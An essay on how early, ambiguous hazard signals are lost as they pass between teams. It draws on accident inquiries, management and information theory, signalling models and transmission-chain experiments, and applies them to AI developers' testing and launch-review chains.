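# Why weak safety signals get lost between organisational units, and what preserves them

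## What a weak safety signal is and the path it travels

A weak safety signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a hazard that does not by itself justify costly action. Examples include an odd test result that nobody can reproduce, a technician's unease about a part that passes inspection, and a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In organisations with many teams, somebody often notices such a sign, but the people who could act on it never hear of it or hear a version that leaves out the worrying part. Investigators have described this pattern after accidents in nuclear power, spaceflight, hospitals and banking. It also matters to companies that develop artificial intelligence, where one team may test a model and another may decide whether to release it.

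The term "weak signal" comes from management research. *The Weak Signal Cultivation Model* (Codourey and Gonzalez, 2026) traces it to Ansoff's 1975 work on organisations that were caught out by sudden change, having had incomplete early signs of it but no means of responding to them. *Weak Signals* (2014), a presentation from the air traffic control bodies EUROCONTROL and DFS, defines a weak signal as information that looks like background noise until someone connects it with other pieces or views it in a different frame. If that is right, a signal's weakness depends partly on who has it. Someone with a single piece may have no good reason to worry, and the other pieces may be in a different department.

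The medical director of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which ran the hospital in the English town of Stafford, had worried about the surgical department since her appointment. She ordered audits and other reviews, which found nothing, and then proposed inviting the Royal College of Surgeons to look. In *Weak Signals in Healthcare*, Carman, Fray and Waterson call this a prime example of a weak signal because the evidence contradicted her but hindsight proved her right. At the time, a sensible colleague could have told her to drop the matter.

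### Three different failures

After an accident, people tend to say that the organisation "missed the warnings". This can mean that nobody noticed a sign, that somebody noticed one but it never reached anyone with the power to respond, or that it reached them and they did nothing. These failures have different remedies. For example, a better instrument helps when nobody notices the sign, but not when a memo about it goes to the wrong person.

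The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, was almost entirely a failure to act on a warning. Choo (2008) recounts in *Organizational disasters* that in mid-1994 internal auditors objected to one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, being in charge of both the front office, which traded, and the back office, which kept the records. They recommended splitting the roles. Their report reached the chief executive of the investment bank, the finance director, the director of treasury and risk, and the chief operating officer. The bank had still not split the roles by February 1995, when unauthorised losses of about $1 billion bankrupted it. Better reporting lines would not have helped much, because the warning had already reached senior executives.

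Signals are lost between organisational units mainly when somebody notices a sign but does not pass it on, or when it is not passed further. Some failures to act also belong in this category, because inaction can result from how a message is worded. Suppose a tester writes that two runs out of fifty looked strange and that there was no time to repeat them, but the summary sent to an executive reads "no blocking issues found". The executive who then approves the launch has received a message and not acted on it, but the signal was already lost when someone wrote the summary.

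### Four steps, and a loss at each

*The life cycle of weak signals related to safety* (Brizon and Wybo, 2009) divides the path into detection, interpretation, transmission and priority setting, each with a barrier. Detection depends on attention and vigilance, and interpretation depends on people's existing picture of the system. Brizon and Wybo link transmission and priority setting to self-confidence and trust in the organisation. Roughly, a person has to trust both the observation and the people who will receive it.

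The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows a loss at every step. The loss in detection came on 28 March 1979, when operators did not realise that a relief valve had stuck open. The valve had opened correctly to let off pressure but then failed to close, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that a command to close the valve had been sent. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the light and believed the valve had shut.

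The operators did see the water level rise in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, but the signal was lost when they interpreted it. They thought the system was filling up when it was leaking, and they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100.

A warning had been lost well before that day. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the emergency water. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island thought this warning could have prevented the accident, but wrote that it "fell between the cracks".

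An example involving priority setting comes from Three Mile Island. After an incident there in April 1978, a control room operator complained to his superiors about problems with the control room. They received the complaint, but the utility took no corrective action.

Some losses involve more than one step. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a different power company, analysed the same misleading combination of rising water level and falling pressure, and in April 1978 his report went to Babcock & Wilcox. The manufacturer took nine months to respond and never told its customers. The delay was a failure of priority setting, and the silence towards customers was a failure of transmission. Every unit that receives a signal has to notice it, make sense of it, rank it and pass it on again, so the four steps are better thought of as a cycle that repeats at each boundary than as a single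 journey.

### Turner's incubation period

By early 1978, an engineer at the manufacturer and an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had each pointed to the same likely mistake, and the engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority was also working on it. None of this reached the people in the control room. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had already described disasters like this. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters, and his book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. According to Choo, Turner analysed 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years.

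Turner's account is a sequence. It begins with a normal state of affairs, in which people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. Then comes the incubation period, often years long, in which events at odds with those beliefs pile up and nobody notices them or grasps what they mean. A precipitating event exposes what has built up, the disaster follows at once, and after the rescue people revise their beliefs. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out his reasons why people overlook the events of the incubation period:

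- They hold rigid assumptions, they are busy with a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or they disregard complaints from outsiders.
- They have trouble handling information in complex situations.
- Their precautions have gone out of date, so that violations pass without notice.
- They are reluctant to fear the worst.

The warnings usually exist, but often in different places. Ford's warranty covered its Explorer cars and Firestone's covered the tyres on them, so neither company had a complete record of the problem when the tyres began to blow out. An insurer, State Farm, detected the first signals in 1998. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, puts the toll before Ford reacted at 500 injuries and roughly 150 deaths.

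Other warnings fit no existing category. Ansell, in *Disaster Incubation*, quotes a summary of Turner by the sociologist Hopkins that lists this as a cause separately from the failure to pass bad news up to senior managers. At Three Mile Island, for example, the quality assurance programme applied only to equipment classed as "safety-related". The relief valve did not have that label, and neither did the water-purifying units that probably started the accident. Codourey and Gonzalez make the same complaint about the standard risk matrix, a grid that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity, because nobody can enter a risk that has no name yet. Turner also saw that powerful groups get to specify which kinds of hazard they recognise.

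Turner's evidence has a weakness common to nearly all accident research. The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that accident investigations cover only systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Many organisations may be incubating problems at any given moment and never have a disaster. So although the incubation period describes well what investigators find when they look back, it is a poor basis for estimating how often a buried warning leads to harm. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

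Macrae (2014), in *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, applied Turner's account to Mid Staffordshire, where estimates of excess deaths between 2004 and 2009 range from 400 to 1,200. He was struck by how much people had already reported. Between January and March 2007, staff filed about one incident report a day on unsafe staffing levels. The first 90 pages of the public inquiry's report list various warnings.

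Carman and colleagues matched the signals in the two inquiry reports with the reasons people gave for not acting on them. When death rates were above average, people questioned how the hospital had coded its data. When the trust lost its star rating in 2004, critics called the rating a blunt tool. When one regulator began an investigation, others decided to wait for the result. Some of these excuses depended on each other. For example, people thought other performance measures would show whether staff cuts were doing harm, but those measures were also unreliable.

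Accounts differ on whether the warnings failed to get through or people failed to act on them. The public inquiry concluded that reports of poor care had not reached the regulators or the bodies that paid for care, and from 2003 to 2006 the hospital's board did not receive reports of patient complaints. Carman and colleagues object that staff had been trying to make managers aware, and cite a 2005 report that followed a whistleblower's complaint. Both accounts can be true, because a complaint may reach a manager but not the board.

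### The units in an AI company

A signal about an AI model usually starts with the people who train or test it. Model evaluation means running the model through set tasks to measure what it can do and how it behaves. Red-teaming means attacking the model to find ways of making it cause harm. The testers work alongside safety teams, who design safeguards and watch for misuse, and security teams, who protect the company's systems and the model from intruders. A large developer may have an internal advisory group above these teams, with members from several departments, followed by the executives and then the board. At launch review, the company weighs the test results and safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

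OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published documents that identify these units. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews a launch by reading reports on the model, assessing the remaining risk and advising on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Signals also arise after release, and OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that monitor how people use its models and pass what they learn back to safety teams upstream.

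In that layout, a tester's doubt needs at least four handovers (points where one person or unit passes information or responsibility to another) to reach the board: to a safety team, to the advisory group, to the executives, and then to the directors. Some of these involve condensing the information. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI gave a Preparedness team the job of combining research, evaluations and monitoring into regular reports for the advisory group, with a summary of the latest evidence. OpenAI dissolved that team in August 2026 and moved its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The duties may well continue, but a reorganisation of this kind moves the handovers, and employees may have had to find out again whom to tell about a concern.

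A chart of committees also doesn't show whether employees' informal concerns reach them. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island listed among the faults there the lack of any group with special responsibility for receiving employees' safety concerns and acting on them. An advisory group that reads formal reports before a launch does part of that job. Whether it also learns that a tester is uneasy but has no finding to report depends on who writes the reports and what they think belongs in them.

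### Why not pass everything upward?

Most weak signals are false alarms, meaning warnings with no hazard behind them. Where real hazards are rare, even a fairly accurate test produces more false alarms than true alarms. Sending every signal up so that none gets lost would therefore take more time than the people at the top have. Even high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents, cannot investigate every anomaly fully.

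Three Mile Island shows the danger of too many alarms. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Early in the accident more than 100 went off, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The plant's designers had recognised this danger but never resolved it. In hospitals, the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire recommended more reporting and wider sharing, but Macrae warns that more information can add noise and spread attention thinner, making weak signals harder to spot.

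Paté-Cornell, an engineer who studies risk, treats this as a problem of setting a threshold. In her example, people get tired of false alerts and switch off a smoke alarm that is too sensitive, but if it is not sensitive enough, the fire is well under way before anyone responds. At the right setting, people still respond and have enough time to do so. That setting depends on how often the hazard occurs, how severe it is, how people respond given the alarm's record, and how much use they can make of the lead time. Choosing it also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a fire.

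Some filtering is therefore unavoidable, and Paté-Cornell wants organisations to ask who can stop a signal from going further. In a company with several layers, many people can. A team lead who decides that a tester's doubt is not worth the advisory group's time is setting a threshold, perhaps without realising it. The lead will hear about it if passing on a doubt wastes the group's afternoon, but may hear nothing for years after holding back a doubt that was justified.

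## Why information shrinks at each handover: the theory

Attenuation is the loss of content, uncertainty or urgency as a signal passes from one person or unit to another. It happens even among competent people who all want the product to be safe. Theorists have described four ways it happens, of which only the last involves a motive to mislead: people report conclusions without the evidence behind them, small losses multiply along a chain, teams judge separately what they should judge together, and people shade their reports to suit their interests.

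### From "3 odd runs in 400" to "no blocking issues"

Suppose a tester at an AI company runs a new model on one kind of task and writes to the team lead: "3 odd runs in 400, cause unknown, some logs missing." The lead, who has a dozen such notes to condense, tells the safety team that the behaviour is "rare, being investigated". The safety team's report for the launch review has one line for each area of testing, and the line for this one reads "no blocking issues".

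Everyone in this invented chain could defend what they wrote. Three in 400 is rare in ordinary speech, somebody is looking into it, and nobody has found a problem that would block a launch. Yet an executive who reads the last version cannot recover any of what the tester knew. The usual name for this is uncertainty absorption, from *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993), a classic of management theory first published in 1958. It means passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. The uncertainty remains, but the people further up do not know about it.

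The count disappears at the first handover. Three odd runs in 400 is a rate of 0.75%, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of rates compatible with the result) is wide, from about 0.15% to 2.2%. The word "rare" also leaves out scale. If people run the released model a million times a day, the company should expect about 7,500 odd runs a day, though the interval allows anything from about 1,500 to 22,000. Whether that matters depends on what goes wrong in an odd run, and the tester had said that the cause was unknown.

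The remark about the missing logs is arguably the worst loss. The confidence interval accounts for chance, but it assumes that the tester could tell which runs were odd. If the logs of 20 runs are missing and the tester counted all 20 as normal, the real number of odd runs could be anywhere from 3 to 23 (up to 5.75%). These 20 runs may not be a random sample either, since a run that goes badly wrong may also fail to save its log. Even an executive who received the interval would be too confident without the remark about the logs.

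The phrase "being investigated" also weakens the warning. A reader will reasonably assume that someone would report back if the investigation found anything serious, and stop thinking about it. By the final version, it is hard to tell "we don't know yet" from "we looked and found nothing".

The tester's ten words would have fitted into the report, but executives do not have time for that much detail on every item. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), which summarises the economist Anthony Downs's work, states that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. Executives therefore need short summaries if they are to hear from many people.

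Raw evidence does not guarantee a better judgement either, because the recipient can filter it himself. Stalin reportedly demanded facts and sources from Soviet intelligence without any analysis. According to the magazine Noema, he dismissed more than 100 warnings in the six months before Germany invaded in 1941, because he could not believe that Hitler would betray him.

### Losses that multiply

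Suppose a share r of the relevant content survives each handover. After n handovers, the share left is rⁿ. In the best-known illustration, from Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), a report passes through six filters, each of which removes half of what reaches it. The top official receives (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of the original, which is less than 2%.

Even if each handover loses less than half the information, the losses add up. The table shows how much survives at different values of r. A tester's doubt would go through four handovers to reach the board of an AI company laid out like OpenAI, and Downs's example has six. The longer chains come from real organisations. According to Light (2017), in *People on People on People*, nurses at American veterans' hospitals in 2002 reported upward through nine formal layers of command, and air traffic controllers through twelve.

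| Share kept at each handover | After 4 | After 6 | After 9 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 63% | 54% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| 80% | 41% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

When Light also counted informal gatekeepers such as chiefs of staff, both chains had nineteen layers. If 90% of a message survived each handover, 14% would remain at the end. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, Gordon Tullock, another economist who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s, held that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. In the formula above, the surviving share shrinks exponentially, but the lost share cannot grow exponentially because it cannot exceed 100%.

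The formula is useful as a warning but measures loss poorly, because it treats every part of a report as equally valuable. A skilled editor can cut 6,400 words to 100 and keep everything a decision depends on. The formula also assumes the same loss at each step, but the first person may cut the padding and leave the next with less to remove. It makes more sense to read r as the chance that one particular item, such as the remark about missing logs, survives a handover. The next question is which kinds of item people tend to drop.

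Downs (1964) proposed in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that distortions often accumulate as the number of levels rises instead of cancelling out. Officials at the top may end up with an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. McKee (2008) offers a possible reason for this in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*. There is too much data to analyse without some theory of which data are signal and which are noise, and in a hierarchy that theory comes from the people who control budgets and promotions. If McKee is right, an item that fits nobody's theory is at risk of being lost at every handover. Both economists argue from incentives, so experimenters have had to measure the size of the losses by passing messages along chains of people.

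Information theory provides a result that does not depend on any fixed r. Let X be the true state of affairs (whether the model has a fault), let Y be the tester's note, and let Z be a summary that the lead writes from the note alone. The data-processing inequality, which Gordon (2022), in *The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies*, applies to the levels of a firm, is

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z).

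The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which reading the note, Y, reduces uncertainty about the fault, X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty before reading the note and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can learn more about the fault from the summary than from the note it came from.

For example, suppose a fault is as likely to be present as absent, so a reliable yes or no would carry one bit of information. Each person in the chain passes on the answer they received but gets it wrong one time in ten. The first person's answer carries 0.53 bits, the second's 0.32 and the third's 0.20.

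When a summary describes different situations in the same words, later readers cannot tell from the summary alone which situation occurred. A test with no odd runs and a test with three odd runs in 400 can both end up as "no blocking issues". To find out whether there were odd runs, the executive has to ask the tester or look at the logs.

The inequality allows for a summary that loses nothing. If the 400 runs are independent and otherwise alike, "3 in 400" is as good a guide to the underlying rate as the full list of results. But if the three odd runs happened one after another on the same machine, their order may be the best clue to the cause, and the count leaves it out. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which questions people will ask later, and when the signal is weak, almost by definition, nobody knows yet what those questions will be.

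Gordon's remedy is to keep the source accessible. In neural networks, a skip connection carries the output of an early layer past the layers in between. Gordon's equivalents in a company are attaching the full report to the executive summary and having an analyst in the room when a superior presents the analyst's work. The executive mostly relies on the summary and turns to the full report when something seems off. Downs made a similar argument in 1964, writing that redundant channels and ways around intermediate levels look inefficient but let top officials check how much the official channels distort information. Neither Gordon nor Downs tested this. Gordon also treats each level of a firm as an efficient compressor of information, which requires people at that level to be able to recover everything they received. Few managers could do that, but the inequality does not depend on it.

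A handover can also add information, so fewer handovers are not always better. The inequality covers only a summary made from the note alone, and real reviewers know other things. A safety engineer might recognise that one of the three odd runs came from a badly configured test, or remember something similar in an earlier model. Removing text that has no bearing on the fault leaves the mutual information unchanged and makes the rest easier to find. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* describes the trade-off for organisations as a whole. As they grow, they gather more information but transmit it less reliably, so in theory an intermediate size is best, although the article does not specify that size.

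### Three teams below the threshold

Evidence can also go to waste when each person who has some of it correctly decides that it is too weak to report.

Suppose that, before anyone looks, a new model has a 1% chance of having a certain fault. The evaluation team, the red team and the team that monitors how the model is used each find something slightly odd. Each finding is four times as likely if the fault is real as if it is not, and the three findings are independent. The company asks staff to report any fault they think is at least 10% likely.

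A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and a finding that is four times as likely if the fault exists multiplies those odds by four. Each team alone therefore gets odds of 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103 or about 4%. That is below the threshold, so no team reports. If someone put the three findings together, the odds would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 99, or about 39%. Even two findings would give 16 to 99, about 14%, so an informal conversation between two testers could have been enough to reach the threshold. The division of labour and the reporting rules hid the information without anyone concealing it, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

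If the threshold were lowered to 3%, each team would send up so many false alarms that people would soon stop reading its reports. Suppose each team has a test that catches 80% of real faults and gives a false alarm in 20% of cases without one, which is the same ratio of four to one. Among 1,000 cases, 10 have the fault, and the test catches 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 198 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 206 alerts are real, or about one in 26.

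Combining the tests works better than lowering the threshold for each. If all three teams test every case and the company follows up whenever at least two raise an alert, it will look at about 112 cases and catch about 9 of the 10 real faults. That is one more fault than a single team would catch, with about half as many cases to follow up. Requiring all three teams to agree would cut the list to 13 cases but miss about half of the real faults. Either rule needs someone who can see all the results, including the negative ones. If two teams raise an alert and the third has checked properly and found nothing, the probability of a real fault falls back to about 4%.

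The 39% depends heavily on the findings being independent, which evidence rarely is in practice. Three teams in one company may have studied the same version of the model, used the same logs, or heard the same rumour. If all three findings come from the same three odd runs, the pooled probability is still 4%, and anyone who multiplies the odds is counting the same evidence three times. McKee describes this error in intelligence work. An analyst who treats repeated observations as new ones gets a narrower confidence interval, and can then tell a decision-maker that the signal is above the level that justifies action when it may not be. If the findings only partly overlap, so that the second and third each double the odds, the pooled odds are 16 to 99, or 14%. People therefore need to know where each finding came from to pool them properly, and uncertainty absorption removes that kind of detail.

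Successive approvals are also not always independent. *Communication In Organizations* discusses a model in which the second reviewer in a hierarchy applies a less strict standard, knowing that the first has already accepted the project. That is reasonable, since the first approval is evidence that the project is sound. But if the first reviewer was relaxed about a doubt because a second review was coming, the two approvals provide less assurance than they appear to.

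For AI developers, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting thresholds on measurable risk indicators in advance. It also suggests triaging red-team findings in several stages, with a more thorough review as a finding proves significant. Such triage would make the 206 alerts manageable because the first look can be quick. If a reviewer discarded nine in ten of the false alarms and mistakenly discarded one in ten of the real ones, about 27 alerts would remain, 7 of them real, so a handover that discards most of what it receives can be very useful. Thresholds on individual indicators help less with pooling signals, because three indicators can each sit just below their limits. Someone would also have to look at the near misses together.

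### When the sender wants the risk to look lower

The theories so far assume that everyone is trying to inform everyone else. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much an informed sender can credibly report to a receiver, who makes the decision, when the two want slightly different things. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver cannot check it.

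In the standard version, the true risk θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the sender knows θ. The receiver chooses a level of precaution y and wants it to match θ, so the receiver's loss is (y − θ)². The sender would prefer slightly less precaution, θ − b, perhaps because any delay falls on the sender's own team, so the sender's loss is (y − θ + b)². Let the bias b be 0.05.

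A sender who wants the risk to look lower cannot credibly report an exact number. If the receiver took numbers at face value, a sender who knew that the risk was 0.50 would report 0.45. A receiver who expected this would add 0.05 to every report, the sender would subtract more, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can in effect report only which of several intervals the risk falls in. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, derives the intervals for a sender who wants a higher action. The same steps, with the direction reversed, apply to a sender who wants the risk to look lower.

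Call the boundaries between intervals a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1. A receiver who learns only that the risk lies in a certain interval does best to choose its midpoint. Now take a sender whose risk is exactly at a boundary aᵢ. This sender must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or else senders close to the boundary would switch to the one they preferred. Since the sender's ideal precaution is aᵢ − b, that point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

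aᵢ − b = ½ [ (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 ].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) − 4b.

Each interval is therefore narrower than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2. If there are three intervals and the lowest has width w, then w + (w − 0.2) + (w − 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.533 and the boundaries are at 0.533 and 0.867. With four intervals, w would be 0.55 and the top interval would be −0.05 wide, which is impossible, so the sender can credibly use at most three messages.

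"Low risk" then covers the bottom 53% of the scale. A tester who puts the risk at 0.05 and one who puts it at 0.50 send the same message, and the receiver responds to both as if the risk were 0.27. "Medium" covers the next third of the scale, and "high" only the top 13%. The sender has no wish to exaggerate bad news, so the receiver can believe it, and this makes "high" the most precise message. Most weak signals fall in the lower and middle parts of the scale, where the messages are vaguest.

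The number of possible messages falls as the bias grows. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and at 0.25 or above the receiver learns nothing. The sender does not gain from this loss of information. Because the receiver allows for the bias, precautions are no lower on average than they would be with full honesty, but they are less well matched to the risk. Wolitzky notes that in this version both sides prefer the more informative outcome. The sender would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth.

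*Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) applies the model to status reports. An engineer learns that accurate reports bring unwanted attention while vague optimism satisfies the manager, until "we're on track" means nothing. McEntire expects this to be worse where the person reading the report also evaluates its writer. He also draws on Canice Prendergast's 1993 model, in which subordinates whose bosses judge them subjectively shade their reports towards what the boss already believes. Those reports could be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

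McEntire argues persuasively that appeals to honesty do little if people's interests stay the same. The claim that communication breaks down altogether is less convincing. In the standard case, this happens only when the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, which is a serious conflict of interest. With a bias of 0.05, the three messages still reduce the receiver's typical error from 0.29 to 0.13. McEntire's three case studies, of Nokia, NASA and the bank Wells Fargo, are all failures, so they cannot show how often organisations with similar incentives communicate well enough.

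The assumption that nobody can check a claim matters even more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it at the other. A test result with its logs attached is closer to the second kind of model, and a receiver who knows that the logs exist can treat a refusal to show them as a bad sign. When logs are missing, the receiver has to rely on the tester's word.

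The model also assumes that the sender gets information without effort. In a later version, Pei's *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (2015), gathering information takes effort, and the sender always passes on everything they gather, since there is little reason to gather information one will not use. Pei also finds that a sender who wants a higher action can be more precise when recommending a high one. By the same logic, a sender who wants risk to look lower can be more precise about low risks, which is the opposite of the pattern above. So the 53% should not be taken as a general law about safety reports. If Pei's version is closer to the truth, the problem is what the tester chose not to investigate, which a rule requiring staff to report everything they know would not fix.

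Asking more than one person can help. Wolitzky describes a case in which two senders tell the whole truth because the receiver will respond to any disagreement with an action they both dislike, such as a long delay. He adds that the assumption behind the simplest version may not be realistic. This arrangement would also punish honest people for disagreeing about weak signals, which they often do because the evidence is ambiguous.

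Giving everyone the same interests would not completely solve the problem either. *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes* (Sobel, 2016) models an organisation whose members all want the same thing but find communication costly, and failures can still arise between units. The model supports letting whoever is best informed decide. In the example of the 400 runs, that might mean letting the tester delay the launch. But the tester is best informed only about those runs, and may know nothing of what the other two teams have found.

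## Experiments on how people and language models pass on risk information

The theory leaves open how much of a message is lost at each handover and which parts are lost first. One way to measure this is a transmission chain, in which one person passes a message to a second, who passes it to a third, while experimenters record each version. Other experiments study a single step, such as interpreting a phrase like "very likely" or deciding whether to give someone bad news. In chains of people, details disappear quickly but the message can become more alarming, so experimenters have to measure loss of content and loss of urgency separately.

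### Details fade, but alarm can grow

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how people passed on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed triclosan with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on.

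The conversations contained 61 different pieces of information in all. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them, 13 came up again in the next conversation, and three reached the last person, all distorted. Seven new pieces appeared along the way, and two of those also reached the last person.

Losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. This is close to r = 0.8 in the formula for losses that multiply, where about a quarter of the content survives six handovers. The chains also diverged, although they had all started from the same articles. By the tenth position, on average 87% of the information in one chain was missing from another. One chain focused on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

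To measure urgency, coders marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both negative and positive statements became rarer along the chain, but positive ones disappeared faster. On the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones remained at the tenth position. If a message started with equal numbers of each, about 69% of those left would be negative. Negative statements therefore increased only relative to positive ones. People late in the chain heard fewer warnings than people early in it, and much less of the evidence for them.

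A warning won't necessarily grow as it moves through an organisation. Participants who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and less worried participants tended to drop the alarming ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25). When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated chains of like-minded people, a neutral message drifted towards the group's initial belief. A launch team that already thinks its model is safe might make a balanced report more reassuring in the same way. The experiment included no like-minded groups, so this drift remains a prediction of the simulation.

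How negative messages become as people pass them on also depends on the subject. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains with 154 people, who communicated in writing. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and half with food additives. Each set of starting articles contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Across the chains, 74% of the positive or negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains.

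Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two at the sixth position. One branch continued as before, while in the other the sixth person also received the original articles, which is close to Gordon's proposal to attach the full report to the executive summary. Sixth-position participants who received the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who did not. But in the nuclear chains, the articles did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements. That comparison had only seven people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

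Reassurance can also spread faster than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants sent "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours in a network, and one of them could know whether a disaster was coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false and the danger signals true. In a related experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people played several rounds. False safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings did better in later rounds, presumably because the players had learned from experience. Employees rarely face the same hazard several times in quick succession, so they have less opportunity to learn this way.

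One possible reason for the difference from the triclosan chains is that talking about a chemical required no decision, whereas people in the network games who believed a warning had to consider evacuating. Weak signals inside a company are more like the evacuation warnings, since taking one seriously may mean delaying a launch.

### Words and numbers for uncertainty

A sender who tries to convey doubt accurately may still be misunderstood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means 10% or less. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries and 17 languages what these words meant to them. Their answers were closer to 50%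 than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and the pattern was similar across countries.

Readers who interpret every probability phrase as closer to 50% than the writer meant will underestimate dangers described as very likely and overestimate those described as very unlikely. Since most weak signals are about dangers described as very unlikely, vague wording could make some of them sound worse than they are. This does not help much if readers ignore the phrase because every report contains it. In the example of the 400 test runs, the tester could avoid the problem by leaving "3 in 400" in the report.

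Managers may remove doubts from a report because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look less credible. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether that fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Their five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and covered topics such as global warming and immigration. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

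That result is encouraging for anyone who can express a doubt as a range, but it may not carry over to a launch review, where the reader has to make a decision and may be annoyed by a doubt that a news reader would accept. Some doubts also can't be expressed as a range. A tester who doesn't know why three runs went wrong can give a range for how often this happens, but not for the cause.

### Reluctance to give bad news

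People also hold back bad news when it is clear. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students in a laboratory learn that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should phone home. Some heard that good news was waiting, and others that it was bad news. When the other participant arrived, students who knew of bad news were more likely than those who knew of good news to pass on the request to phone home without saying what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

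The students had not caused the bad news, and nobody was going to punish them for it. In the models of strategic communication in the previous section, people distort a report only when they have a conflict of interest, but these students did it with hardly any. They left out the part that conveyed urgency. Someone who hears only "call home when you can" has received most of the words but may not call right away.

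In *"Why didn't somebody tell me?"*, Mark Keil and colleagues (2004) studied the same question in software projects. Participants played the role of someone who knew that a project was in trouble and had to decide whether to report it. They were less willing to report it when the organisation's climate discouraged bad news, and when they could hide the information from managers who had no other way of finding out. The second result matters for safety teams because a signal that only one tester has seen most needs reporting but is also the easiest to hide. However, participants were saying what they would do in a fictional company, where speaking up carried no risk for them, so they may have overstated their willingness to report.

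### Near misses that look like successes

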